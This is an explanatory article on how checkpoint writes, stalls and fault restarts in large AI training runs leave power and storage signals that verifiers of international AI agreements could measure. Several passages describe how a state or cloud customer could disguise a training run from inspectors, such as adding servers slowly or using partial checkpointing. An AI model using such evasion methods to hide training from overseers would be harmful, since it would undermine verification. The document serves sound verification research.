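# Checkpoint Writes, Cluster-Wide Stalls and Fault Restarts as Signs of Large AI Training Runs

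## Why long training runs leave marks, and why a verifier would look for them

Checkpoint writes, cluster-wide stalls and fault restarts recur throughout the weeks or months of a large AI training run. Each has a physical effect outside the computation, either a burst of traffic to the storage system or a dip and recovery in the processors' power draw. Researchers who study how governments could check compliance with an agreement on AI are interested in these effects because a meter on a power line or storage network can detect them without giving an inspector the model, data or code.

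### One training step, and why everyone must finish it

A language model consists of a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations and a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. Training sets the weights in many small steps. In each step, the processors run a batch of text through the model and compare its predictions with the text that followed. They then compute the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce that error. The next batch starts from the new weights. A large run repeats this step hundreds of thousands of times.

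No single processor could hold a frontier model in memory or finish the work in a useful time, so developers split the job in two ways. A group of processors jointly holds one copy of the model, and many such groups, called data-parallel replicas, process different parts of the batch at the same time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Each replica used 128 of Nvidia's H100 processors and handled 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step (a token is a word or a piece of one). The whole batch held about 16 million tokens, which implies about 128 replicas and 16,000 processors. The paper estimates that each step took 6.2 seconds.

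Each replica processes different text, so it finishes its share of the batch with a different gradient. If each applied its own gradient, the copies would become different models. The replicas therefore average their gradients first, and all apply the same update. At 16 bits per value, each replica has to send roughly 810 gigabytes and receive the same amount every step. In this arrangement, called synchronous training, all processors finish each step together, so the slowest delays the rest. In looser schemes, replicas take a hundred or more steps between exchanges, but the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite for these schemes used far smaller models.

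The same dependence makes a run fragile. When a processor fails mid-step, its part of the average never arrives. The others wait, and after a time limit the software usually ends the whole job. The run's progress is held in working memory, which is lost when the job ends, so the job periodically saves a checkpoint. The checkpoint contains the weights and the optimizer state, which is the running statistics on past gradients that the update rule needs. After a failure, the operator replaces or bypasses the faulty machine, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. This is routine work. Meta's engineers counted more than 400 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.

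During inference, when a finished model answers requests, the weights no longer change, and one replica can answer a request without communicating with the others. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a replica of some of the best models of 2024 needs a minimum of around ten chips, and that efficiency improves up to perhaps 128. Chips within a replica still depend on one another, so a failed chip can take its replica out of service. The system then sends new requests to the other replicas, and users see a delay at worst. A replacement replica reads the same weights from storage, so the system has no progress to save.

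Training requires far more communication between chips than inference does. For a group of 128 chips, Scher and Thiergart estimate 85 kilobytes per second of tokens during inference, against 131 gigabytes per second of gradients in each direction during training, a ratio of about 1.5 million. The inference figure is extrapolated from a 16-chip test and neither figure allows for compression, but the difference would still be large even if the estimates were considerably wrong.

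### The three marks

Between checkpoints, a language-model run reads text at a modest rate and writes little except logs. Each checkpoint produces a burst of writes, as every processor that holds a distinct piece of the model sends that piece to storage at about the same time. Data-parallel replicas are identical, so the job needs to save only one of them, and the size of the burst depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of processors. At two bytes each, 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes, and the optimizer state adds more. A meter on the storage network would record peaks of nearly equal volume, spaced by the checkpoint interval.

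In a cluster-wide stall, all or nearly all of a job's processors wait at once, perhaps for a checkpoint to leave their memory or for one slow machine to deliver its gradient. An idle processor draws much less power than one that is multiplying matrices, so thousands stopping and starting together affect a building's electricity supply. Meta reported that during the training of Llama 3.1 405B, such simultaneous changes moved the data center's consumption by tens of megawatts. A large inference service also has peaks and troughs, but they follow user demand, and its replicas do not have to wait for each other at a common step.

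A fault restart is longer and less regular. Power falls without warning and stays low while the software detects the failure and the operator finds a replacement machine. The processors then read the saved state back, causing a surge of storage traffic in the opposite direction from a checkpoint write, before power suddenly returns to full across the whole job. Nobody schedules fault restarts, so a verifier could not expect them at fixed times, but could recognise them by the order of these events.

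### Telling training from inference without reading the code

Some proposed agreements would forbid or cap large training runs but let the same hardware keep serving existing models. Scher and Thiergart use this as one of three example goals for verification. An operator could prove that it was not training by cutting the power to its chips, but they think too much would be lost where the systems do valuable or critical work. They also concede that the size of a training run is an imperfect measure of danger, and likely to become a worse one as risk shifts to inference and the further training of existing models. Still, a limit on training is simpler to define and perhaps easier for states that distrust each other to agree on.

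A verifier who finds a building full of busy chips still has to work out what they are computing. Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so a single operation doesn't show which one is running. Inspectors could read the code, but in some futures that Scher and Thiergart consider, a government would guard its AI code and weights as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. This is why a verifier might want to use workload classification, which means deciding from measurements what kind of computation is running.

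The proposal in this form comes from *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which assigns the task to companies that rent out computing power. These companies already know from their billing records how many accelerators (specialised AI processors) a customer has, how they are networked and how many hours they run. This is enough to rule out most customers, who could not train a frontier model with what they rent. For the rest, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the provider collect labelled measurements on its own hardware and use them to set thresholds or train a classifier. The provider would then ask the customer to declare the job's purpose, compare the declaration with the classifier's output, and investigate where the result is uncertain.

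Heim and colleagues' table of observable attributes includes power draw, network traffic between and within servers, the utilisation of processor cores and memory, the number formats in use, and changes to the weights in memory, which nobody could yet monitor. It has no entry for storage traffic, checkpoints or restarts. They expect utilisation to be fairly constant during training and to vary during inference. This is mostly compatible with stalls and restarts, because the two patterns appear at different time scales. An hourly average of a healthy run can look flat while a record taken every second shows the dips. A provider that kept only the hourly averages would lose the shorter marks.

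Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished AI workloads of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy, but they caution that researchers in this field mostly ran the labelled jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations. They add that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Scher and Thiergart list simultaneous changes across many processors among the differences between training and inference that they label speculative. Their examples are the beginning of a run and the "logging of intermediate checkpoints". They mostly explain the beginning, when many idle chips start to process inputs and energy use, network traffic and memory use jump together, but they add that similar patterns may occur at other points. They do not list restarts after a fault, although a restart also ends with many chips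 starting work together.

They think an operator could probably spoof the signal with a small loss of performance, for instance by adding servers to the job slowly or by using distributed training techniques. Adding servers slowly hides the start of a run, and an operator could do it again after every fault, though this would take some time. It doesn't hide a checkpoint three weeks later, when all the servers are already working. To hide that, the operator has to change how the replicas synchronise or how the job saves its state.

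Scher and Thiergart are also sceptical of this kind of measurement more generally. They consider a register in which the operator outlines its workloads and supplies high-level chip measures as supporting evidence. Unless someone re-runs parts of the declared work to check the results, a state could probably fake both the register and the measurements, so together they offer no strong guarantee. The main question is how much the disguise would slow training. In one example, an operator makes training 20 per cent slower so that it resembles inference. In another, training normally uses 40 per cent of a chip's capacity and inference 20 per cent, so a perfect imitation would double the length of the run, and Scher and Thiergart think a state might accept even this. These figures are illustrative, and the classification studies they cite did not test operators trying to disguise their workloads,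 so the real slowdown is unknown.

Scher and Thiergart see two ways to strengthen the verifier's position. An inspector with temporary access to the code could watch a permitted inference job, record its power draw and network activity, and afterwards check only that the readings stay close to that baseline. The operator would then have to imitate one known pattern, a much narrower target than inference in general. Inspectors could also restrict the network connections between small groups of chips, so that tokens could pass at a useful speed but gradients could not. This would make large-scale training impractical rather than detect it, and they regard it as the harder of the two methods to cheat.

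*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead uses power meters to estimate how much computing a data center did in total. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features on the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In the sensor layer, the operator declares its workloads and a physically secured set of computers checks the declarations, for example by reproducing parts of the workloads. The declared jobs must add up to the total estimated from the meters, so a hidden training run would appear as unexplained computing, whatever its rhythm.

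This answers the objection about re-running, but the scheme probably needs separate trusted clusters as well as sensors that someone has to build and install. Baker and colleagues also list predicting the power signature of a given workload on a given cluster as an open problem. They consider only activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, partly because small jobs could go undetected within the sensors' margin of error.

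### Cooperative, indifferent and concealing operators

Much of the disagreement about spoofing comes from different assumptions about the party under inspection. In a cloud service, the provider does the checking and the customer controls the workload, so the customer takes the operator's role as the party being inspected.

A cooperative customer declares what it is running and answers questions about it, so a verifier can use the marks to corroborate its account. If the customer's log records a checkpoint at a certain time, the storage network should show a burst at that time. If the two don't match, the verifier first calls the customer. Heim and colleagues build their procedure around such declarations, but they warn that a provider and a developer that belong to the same firm, or have close financial ties, have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports.

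An indifferent operator neither helps a verifier nor tries to hide its training runs. It runs its jobs in whatever way is fastest and cheapest, and any marks are a by-product. In six interviews, commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect cluster-level and server-level data to understand workloads and improve their services. High accuracy in published tests is evidence of how well detection works on this kind of operator. That evidence can go out of date, since an engineer who shortens a stall to save money also weakens the mark.

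An operator hiding a training run will give up efficiency to avoid detection. It can leave processors underused, choose unusual number formats, or split one run into several that look unrelated. Heim and colleagues suggest that the lost efficiency might deter a customer whose training run costs tens of millions of dollars. Scher and Thiergart, who have a state in mind, expect it to accept those losses. Each view is reasonable for the adversary it considers, but the second is the safer assumption for an agreement between rival governments. If an operator may be hiding its training this way, the absence of bursts and dips is very weak evidence that no training is happening. Their presence is stronger evidence of training, because an operator forbidden to train has little reason to imitate it, but only to the extent that permitted work does not produce the same pattern.

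## Checkpoint writes: size, interval and route to storage

A verifier who knows how many weights a model has can calculate the size of its checkpoints without any meter readings, because developers save much the same things in them. When the writes happen, and how sharply they stand out on a storage network, depend far more on the saving software and the storage hardware.

### What a checkpoint contains

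Most large language models compute with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each. Many of the changes that a training step makes to the weights are too small for 16 bits and would round to zero. The job therefore keeps a 32-bit copy of every weight, called the master weights, at four bytes each. It applies the updates to the master weights, then rounds them to get the 16-bit weights for the next step. Adam, the most common update rule, also uses two 32-bit running averages per weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. These averages, called the optimizer moments, take another eight bytes per weight.

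The total is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes per parameter (weight). For Llama 3.1 405B this is 5.67 terabytes, seven times the size of the 16-bit weights alone. A checkpoint also holds small items such as the state of the random-number generator. It doesn't need the gradients, because the next step computes new ones.

Published checkpoint sizes agree with this once the units are clear. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf benchmarks, added checkpoint saving to version 2.0 of its storage benchmark. It lists 105 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters, 912 gigabytes for 70 billion and 5.29 terabytes for 405 billion, or about 13 bytes per parameter. But the benchmark reports speeds in binary gigabytes, which are 7 per cent larger than decimal ones. If its sizes use the same unit, they come to almost exactly 14 bytes per parameter. The 912 gigabytes would then be 979 in decimal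 units, and a survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), gives 980 for a model of the same size.

Sources give different checkpoint sizes for the benchmark's largest model. MLCommons lists 15 terabytes for one trillion parameters, while *The MLPerf Storage Benchmark and Lustre* (Wilson and De Salvador, 2026) lists 18 terabytes for the model of that nominal size. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* puts the parameter count at 1.25 trillion, which would need 17.5 terabytes.

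Checkpoints from actual training jobs fit as well. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports a 13.8-terabyte checkpoint for a model with a trillion parameters. In *LayerCheck*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 106.6 gigabytes for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7.6 billion parameters, which is 14.0 bytes per parameter.

Some accounts give 12 bytes per parameter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 840 gigabytes for 70 billion parameters because it counts only the master weights and moments. The software can recover the 16-bit weights by rounding the master weights. NVIDIA counts gradients but leaves out the master weights, and gets 782 gigabytes. These are apparently binary gigabytes, which would make the total the same. A verifier who divided a 12-byte checkpoint by 14 would underestimate the model's parameter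 count by a seventh, which is tolerable for judging whether a run is large.

Lower-precision arithmetic doesn't necessarily shrink the file. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which describes a way to split trillion-parameter models across processors, converts low-precision weights to 16 bits when saving them. Storing the moments in smaller number formats would have more effect. Using 16 bits for each moment would reduce the total to 10 bytes per parameter.

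### One copy, however many processors

The job needs to save only one of its identical data-parallel replicas. VAST Data's *A Checkpoint on Checkpoints in LLMs* gives the example of a cluster of 128 servers, each with eight processors, divided into 16 groups of eight servers. Each group holds a complete copy of the model, but only one group writes the checkpoint, with one file from each of its 64 processors.

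Other training software saves memory by dividing the optimizer state among the replicas. Every processor then writes a slice, and the slices add up to one copy. Meta reported that each processor saved between one megabyte and four gigabytes per Llama 3 checkpoint. Dividing 5.67 terabytes equally among 16,384 processors would give about 350 megabytes each, which is within that range.

A production record supports the same conclusion. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers the training of a 102-billion-parameter model on 60 servers, arranged as six replicas. Each server wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, for a total of about 1.2 terabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. Six full copies would have taken more than seven terabytes.

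### Four ways to save

In a blocking save, training stops until the whole checkpoint is on storage. The software copies each processor's share into the server's main memory, converts it to a stream of bytes and writes it to global storage, the shared system that all servers reach over a network. The standard save function in PyTorch, a widely used training library, performs these stages one after another, as Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*. Training resumes only when the slowest writer finishes. For a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint, the write alone takes about 6 seconds at one terabyte per second and nearly two minutes at 50 gigabytes per second. The storage network traffic surges while the processors stall, so a verifier can measure the same event in two ways.

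An asynchronous save stops training only for the first part of this work. The software separates the large arrays of numbers from the smaller items, prepares the smaller items for writing, and copies the arrays into main memory. Some systems pause training for the copy, while others make it during the next step's calculations, when the weights don't change, and pause only if it hasn't finished when the optimizer is ready to overwrite the weights. A background process then writes the data to storage while training continues.

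The pause can become very short. *ByteCheckpoint* (2024) reports a test with a text model in which training stalled for 0.36 seconds during a save that took 8.59 seconds in total. *Cosmos 3* (2026), on a family of models for robots and other physical systems, reports that replacing blocking saves every 30 minutes with asynchronous saving cut total training time by 4 per cent for the smaller model and 9 per cent for the larger. If nearly all of that gain came from removing the pauses, each blocking save must have taken between one and three minutes. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) reports that a set of changes including asynchronous saving cut blocking time by 77 per cent.

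Global storage still receives every byte, but the write no longer coincides with a long stall. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes software that writes checkpoints in a separate process from training, so a checkpoint already in main memory can reach storage after the job has crashed. A verifier could then see a write burst begin or continue after the power has dropped.

Writing checkpoints in the background can still slow training. *Checkmate*, by Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, reports a test with a small language model on four servers, in which each training step took 1.77 seconds and the software saved after every one. Blocking saves made training 9.5 times slower, and asynchronous saves still made it 8.45 times slower. The copy competes with training for the hardware, and each background write has to finish before the next save starts, or unfinished copies would fill the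 memory. Dividing the checkpoint among the servers reduced the slowdown to 3.5 times. Few operators would save after every step, but the test shows why a short pause alone doesn't keep frequent saves from slowing training.

A layered save adds a stage between main memory and global storage. Processors save often to node-local storage, the memory or drives inside their own servers, and a background process copies some of these checkpoints to global storage. This copying is called a checkpoint drain. A local save takes one to two seconds, according to *Take a Break*, a presentation from the memory manufacturer Micron (Mazzie, 2026). If a server fails completely, its local copy is lost and the job has to return to an older checkpoint.

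That loss is rare enough for the arrangement to work. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) cites 5 per cent as the share of Llama 3's failures that took out a whole server. Most faults affect one processor or network link and leave the local checkpoint intact. Lockwood works for VAST Data, a storage vendor whose systems record what arrives at global storage. He cannot observe the training servers, so he infers the local saves from the pattern of arrivals. He found that drains ran at 50 to 200 gigabytes per second, with no clear relation to model size. At those rates a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint takes 28 to 113 seconds to drain.

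Lockwood also calculates the storage speed an operator needs by dividing the checkpoint size by the time available for the drain. That time is the checkpoint interval multiplied by the checkpoint overlap (the share of the interval that the drain occupies). With an interval of 15 minutes and an overlap of 10 per cent, 5.67 terabytes must arrive in 90 seconds, which requires 63 gigabytes per second. An operator has little reason to pay for much more speed, since the processors keep working during the drain. A verifier should therefore expect moderate writes lasting a minute or so each, with several local saves between them that never appear on the storage network.

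More elaborate layering reduces the overhead further. On 16 processors, *TierCheck* (2026) reports 62.8 to 82.7 per cent less overhead from saving checkpoints than two earlier research systems, CheckFreq and GEMINI (unrelated to Google's Gemini models).

GEMINI uses the fourth method, which keeps the checkpoint in other servers' memory and sends nothing to global storage. It sends each copy over the training network when that network has spare capacity. The processors still have to copy their state out, and Bhardwaj and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 3.47 times when GEMINI saved after every step.

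Checkmate, built by Bhardwaj and colleagues, removes the copying as well. The network switches duplicate the gradients that the replicas exchange and send them to a separate group of servers without AI processors. These servers start from the same model and apply the same updates, so they have a current checkpoint after every step. With 12 training servers and four of the additional ones, training ran about as fast as with no checkpoints. The results for a model of Llama 3's size come from simulation. An operator using either system would probably still write checkpoints to durable storage, since a power failure across the building would erase every copy in memory, but those writes could be many hours apart.

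### How often to save

Every save with a pause costs time, and long gaps between saves mean more repeated work after a failure. Let *C* be the pause for each save, *T* the checkpoint interval and *M* the mean time to interruption, the average running time between events that stop the job. Saving takes up a fraction *C/T* of the run. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys *T*/2 of work, so repeated work takes up a fraction *T*/(2*M*). The sum of the two fractions is smallest when they are equal, which gives the Young/Daly rule:

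*T* = √(2 × *C* × *M*)

Meta's 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days put *M* at 3.09 hours. The rule then gives the following intervals.

| Pause for each save | Best interval | Share of time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 10 seconds | 7.9 minutes | 4.2% |
| 30 seconds | 13.6 minutes | 7.3% |
| 60 seconds | 19.3 minutes | 10.4% |

Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated the Llama 3 run, assuming that a save adds 28 per cent to the length of a step, and found the least waste with a save every 32 steps. If a step takes 6.2 seconds, as Scher and Thiergart estimate, the pause is 1.7 seconds and the rule also gives an interval of 32 steps, or 197 seconds. The exact match is partly luck, because the researchers tried only powers of two. The simulated run still wastes more than 300,000 processor-hours at this interval, against 1.7 million with a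 save every half hour.

Engineers also use simpler targets. MLCommons suggests about 20 checkpoints per expected failure, with pauses taking no more than 5 per cent of the time. For 16,000 processors this means a save every 9.3 minutes and a pause of at most 28 seconds. For 100,000 it means every 1.5 minutes and at most 4.4 seconds. Mazzie wants a save every 30 to 40 seconds at the larger scale, mainly because he aims to lose only 2.5 per cent of the time. Lockwood proposes an interval of a tenth of the mean time to interruption, and calls the fraction relatively arbitrary. These are design targets, and production runs can save much less often. Lablup recorded intervals of more than two hours for most of its run.

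The rule assumes that failures are equally likely at any moment. Lablup notes that actual losses don't fit this assumption well, because operators sometimes stop a job just after a checkpoint and lose only a few minutes of work, while unexpected failures can erase two or three hours of it.

Asynchronous saving breaks a more basic assumption of the rule, that the pause in training is a save's only overhead. With ByteCheckpoint's 0.36-second stall, the rule gives an interval of 90 seconds, and the interval approaches zero as the pause does. In practice, the interval can't be shorter than the time the background write takes, which is 113 seconds for a 5.67-terabyte checkpoint at 50 gigabytes per second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes saving with so little overhead that storage and network bandwidth set the maximum frequency, although the model's developers still chose a frequency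 for each training stage by weighing the overhead against the work that could be lost. A run that saved at the maximum frequency would write almost continuously, leaving no gaps for a verifier to time.

Layered saving needs two intervals, one for each kind of loss. If one failure in 20 destroys a local checkpoint, such losses come about 62 hours apart, while failures of all kinds come 3.09 hours apart. If each save causes the same pause, the best interval between drains is √20, or about 4.5, times the best interval between local saves. A meter on global storage records only the drains. A verifier who applied the rule to them without knowing about the local saves would conclude that the pauses were longer, or the hardware more reliable, than they were.

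### From Llama 3's bursts to partial saves

Meta's storage for Llama 3, which it described in 2024, ran the company's Tectonic file system on 7,500 servers with solid-state drives and held 240 petabytes. It could sustain two terabytes per second and reach seven at its peak. Meta said that checkpoint writes were highly bursty and saturated the storage network for short periods, which it considered a major challenge. Its engineers wanted shorter pauses and more frequent checkpoints, so that less work would be lost in a failure.

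At those speeds, a 5.67-terabyte write takes 0.8 to 2.8 seconds. A meter that stored only one average per minute would show 95 gigabytes per second for that minute, less than 5 per cent of what the system could sustain. The volume would still be correct, but the average would give little idea of how fast the data was written during the burst.

Recent benchmark results are in the same range. ALCF's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports that the Aurora supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory wrote the benchmark's checkpoint for a 405-billion-parameter model in under 10 seconds, at nearly one terabyte per second, using an eighth of its DAOS storage servers. For the 2026 round, StorageReview reports checkpoint speeds of up to 877 binary gigabytes per second, and 133 for NVIDIA's fastest entry on object storage, the type common in commercial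 clouds. At the slower speed, a 5.67-terabyte write would take about 40 seconds. The benchmark measures how fast storage can save and load a stand-in for the model state, so these speeds are closer to the maximum than to those of a typical training run.

Lablup's production figures are much lower. Over 406 bursts, writes averaged about 40 gigabytes per second, or 16 per cent of the storage system's maximum of 250. During the 55 days of records, the peak rate fell from about 43 to 31 gigabytes per second while the volume per server stayed the same. Lablup could not establish the cause. Volume is therefore a better measure for a verifier than peak speed, which can change without any change in the model.

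Software also affects write speed. Training programs often split a checkpoint into hundreds or thousands of files, which the file system spends time creating and tracking. Gossman and colleagues combined small pieces into larger writes and reached up to 3.9 times the write speed of DataStates-LLM, a research system for asynchronous saving, and up to 7.6 times that of TorchSnapshot, a PyTorch tool. This approach would make the bursts shorter and sharper. But the bursts alone don't indicate a large run. *Benchmarking Storage Systems for Machine Learning Workloads Using NIO Bench* (Morris, Mistreanu and Louie, 2026) reports writes of 2 to 3.5 gigabytes per second from saving an image-generation model trained on one consumer graphics card.

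Unlike these systems, which save the full state each time, Sun and colleagues' LayerCheck saves only the parts that have changed enough to matter. A language model is a stack of layers, and some change faster than others during training. LayerCheck adds up the average relative change in each layer and writes that layer, with its optimizer moments, when the total reaches a threshold, by default 0.1 per cent for most layers. It also writes any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without being saved. After a failure, it assembles a model from the latest copy of each layer, even though the copies come from different steps. In tests, the final loss (the measure of prediction error) differed by at most 0.54 per cent from that of an uninterrupted run.

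Full checkpoints of Qwen2.5-7B after each of 1,692 steps came to 180 terabytes, while LayerCheck's 277 writes averaged 4.35 gigabytes and totalled 1.2 terabytes. Much of this reduction comes from using a save at every step as the baseline, which hardly any operator would choose. In their recovery tests, Sun and colleagues had conventional methods save every 106 steps, to match the average age of LayerCheck's saved layers. Full saves at that interval would produce about 16 checkpoints totalling 1.7 terabytes, only about 40 per cent more than LayerCheck wrote.

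LayerCheck changes the pattern of writes much more than the total amount written. It replaces sixteen regular bursts of 107 gigabytes with 277 small writes, most containing a single layer, at times that depend on how fast each layer is changing. A verifier looking for peaks of equal volume at equal intervals would miss these writes, although the total data written over the run would still be close to the expected amount. Sun and colleagues tested LayerCheck only in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, on one server with eight processors. Weights usually change faster when a model is trained from scratch, so more layers would reach the threshold at each step, and the writes could become large again.

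## Faults and restarts: how often a run stops and how it resumes

Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100 processors. This is the best-known public record of how often a large run stops. Meta had planned 47 of the interruptions, either for automated maintenance such as firmware upgrades or to change the configuration or training data. The other 419 were unexpected.

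Faulty processors caused 148 of the unexpected interruptions, and errors in the processors' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Software bugs caused 54, network switches and cables 35, and unplanned maintenance of individual servers 32. About 78 per cent of the total came from confirmed or suspected hardware problems, according to the paper. The paper wrongly lists the share for faulty processors as 30.1 per cent, when 148 is 35 per cent of 419. The counts add up to 419, and by those counts processor faults of all kinds make up 64 per cent, compared with 58.7 per cent in the text.

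Meta still spent more than 90 per cent of the 54 days on useful training, so it lost less than 130 hours, or an average of under 17 minutes per interruption, including the work that the job had to repeat. Software handled nearly all the restarts, and engineers had to intervene significantly only three times. Other developers had less automation. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that they usually restarted interrupted jobs by hand, so the length of a gap also depended on how soon somebody noticed the interruption.

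Published figures for the average time between stops on the Llama 3 run differ because they are calculated differently. The figure of 3.09 hours covers only unexpected stops. Including planned stops gives 2.78 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes this as the time between hardware failures, although it also covers stops for maintenance and software bugs. Lockwood gives 2.5 hours, which is the productive 90 per cent of the time divided by all 466 interruptions.

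### From the fault to the next new step

A restart begins when a processor, a network link or a whole server fails and the other processors stop to wait at the next exchange of data. If the fault crashes a program, it usually leaves an error message, and ByteDance detects it in about a minute. A hang takes longer to notice because the job stops writing to its logs without any program crashing. Hangs made up about a tenth of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted on the company's platform over three months. The processors wait until a timer in the communication software runs out. PyTorch's default is about ten minutes, and Wan and colleagues also mention limits of 30 or 60 minutes.

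ByteDance shortens the wait by inspecting the hardware directly, which reveals a lost processor within 10 seconds and a crashed network card within 30. It also treats 10 minutes without traffic between servers as a sign that the job has hung. A verifier with a meter on the training network could detect the same gap in traffic without seeing any logs.

The operator then has to find the faulty part. Drawing on their experience at Meta, Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024) explain in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* that a timeout is a poor guide, because the processor that reports it may be healthy and waiting for another one. The search takes ByteDance 2 to 15 minutes when the error messages are clear, but one hang took its engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. In another case, they needed over eight hours of tests to find processors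 that were producing wrong results without reporting errors. To save time, ByteDance sometimes removes a whole group of servers, typically eight, even though only one or two are faulty.

Meta has a faster method for diagnosing hangs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that records which processors have joined each exchange and traces the hang to the one holding up the whole job. The analysis takes less than five seconds, even with 32,000 processors. In a test with about 1,500 deliberately caused failures, the program identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time, although the jobs in that test used only hundreds of processors.

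Replacing the faulty server can take longer than finding it. If the operator releases all the job's processors and requests a new set from the scheduler, the allocation alone takes up to five minutes at Meta. At ByteDance, this kind of restart took 454 seconds on 2,048 processors and 768 seconds on 16,384, measured from the request to the resumed job. Both companies therefore keep standby servers ready. Standbys made ByteDance's restarts nearly 11 times faster, and its failure statistics suggest that four are almost always enough for a job on 1,024 servers.

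Restarting on the same machines, with no replacements, resolved 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large ByteDance jobs. *Leto* (2026), which describes a method for recovering on surviving hardware, cites a study of 256 processors in which the share was 73 per cent.

Next, the software rebuilds the connections among all the processors. Salpekar and colleagues measured 17 seconds for this with 16,000 processors and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Starting the training program, checking the hardware and reading the checkpoint add further time, which hardly grows with the size of the job. The first training step can then last several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step, because the software has to load batches of data in advance and compile parts of the program. At the largest scale, the job was stopped for up to ten minutes in total, even after Meta had put considerable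 work into shortening restarts. Each test used so much hardware that the researchers could not repeat it to average out chance variation.

Once the processors are busy again, they first repeat the lost steps. Repeated steps use as much power and network traffic as new ones, so the two look the same in power and network measurements. Storage records are a better guide to how much work was lost. If the job saves after a fixed number of steps, its next checkpoint comes a full interval after training resumes, however close it was to saving when the fault occurred. The lost work is then the time between the last write and the fault. This doesn't hold if the job keeps newer checkpoints in node-local storage, because it can resume from one of those and reach its next global write sooner.

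Each failure therefore costs the time needed to restart, *u*, on top of the *T*/2 of repeated work in the Young/Daly rule. With *f* failures per day and both times in days, Kokolis and colleagues approximate the effective share of training time as

1 − *f* × (*u* + *T*/2)

They apply this to a hypothetical run on 16,000 processors in one of Meta's research clusters. If restarting takes five minutes, saving every hour would leave about 70 per cent of the time for useful training, and saving every five minutes would leave 93 per cent. The approximation holds only while restarts and repeated work take up little of the time between failures, which is no longer true of the largest runs.

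### How often larger runs fail

Kokolis and colleagues analysed 11 months of records from two Meta research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100 processors (the generation before the H100) and one with about 8,000. If every server fails independently at the same rate *r* per day, a job on *N* servers runs for an average time between failures of

1/(*N* × *r*)

Doubling the number of servers therefore halves the time between failures. The formula matched the records well for jobs on more than 32 and up to about 4,000 processors, where the data ended. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one 2.34, perhaps because the larger cluster's jobs put more strain on the hardware. At the higher rate, a job on 16,384 processors would fail every 1.8 hours and one on 131,072 every 14 minutes.

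Small jobs failed more often than the formula predicts. Those on a single server of eight processors ran for an average of 47.7 days before failing, against a predicted 154. The study attributes such deviations mostly to experimental use, which caused related failures. It also reports an average of 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 processors, which is hard to reconcile with the formula's 29 hours at that size and the study's own figure of around 10 hours for about 4,000 processors. The failure rate per server is safer to extrapolate from.

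Llama 3's 419 interruptions on 2,048 servers come to 3.8 per 1,000 server-days, between the rates of the two research clusters. Some much smaller runs had roughly similar rates. At Llama 3's rate, a job on 480 processors would stop every four or five days, and *LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an open 65-billion-parameter model, describes hardware problems almost every week on a cluster of that size. A job on 1,000 processors would stop about every two days, and *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* cites one operator with a failure every one to two days at that scale. But it also cites Meta's older OPT-175B, which stopped more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 processors, about six times Llama 3's rate.

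ByteDance's two production jobs each used 9,600 processors. The first trained a conventional model and had 175 incidents in three months, or 155 excluding restarts to change code or data. The second trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token, and had 125 incidents in one month, or 94 with the same exclusion. The mixture-of-experts model needed more custom code, which brings more bugs, rollbacks and deliberate restarts. A verifier therefore can't assume that the failure rate depends only on the hardware.

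These counts are easy to confuse with ByteDance's totals for its whole platform. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), a paper on network failures, cites 38,236 explicit failures alongside the three-month job on 9,600 processors. If all of them had occurred in that job, it would have failed every three and a half minutes and could not have reached the effective training time of up to 97 per cent that ByteDance reports. The number fits the whole platform, which ran 778,135 training jobs in three months.

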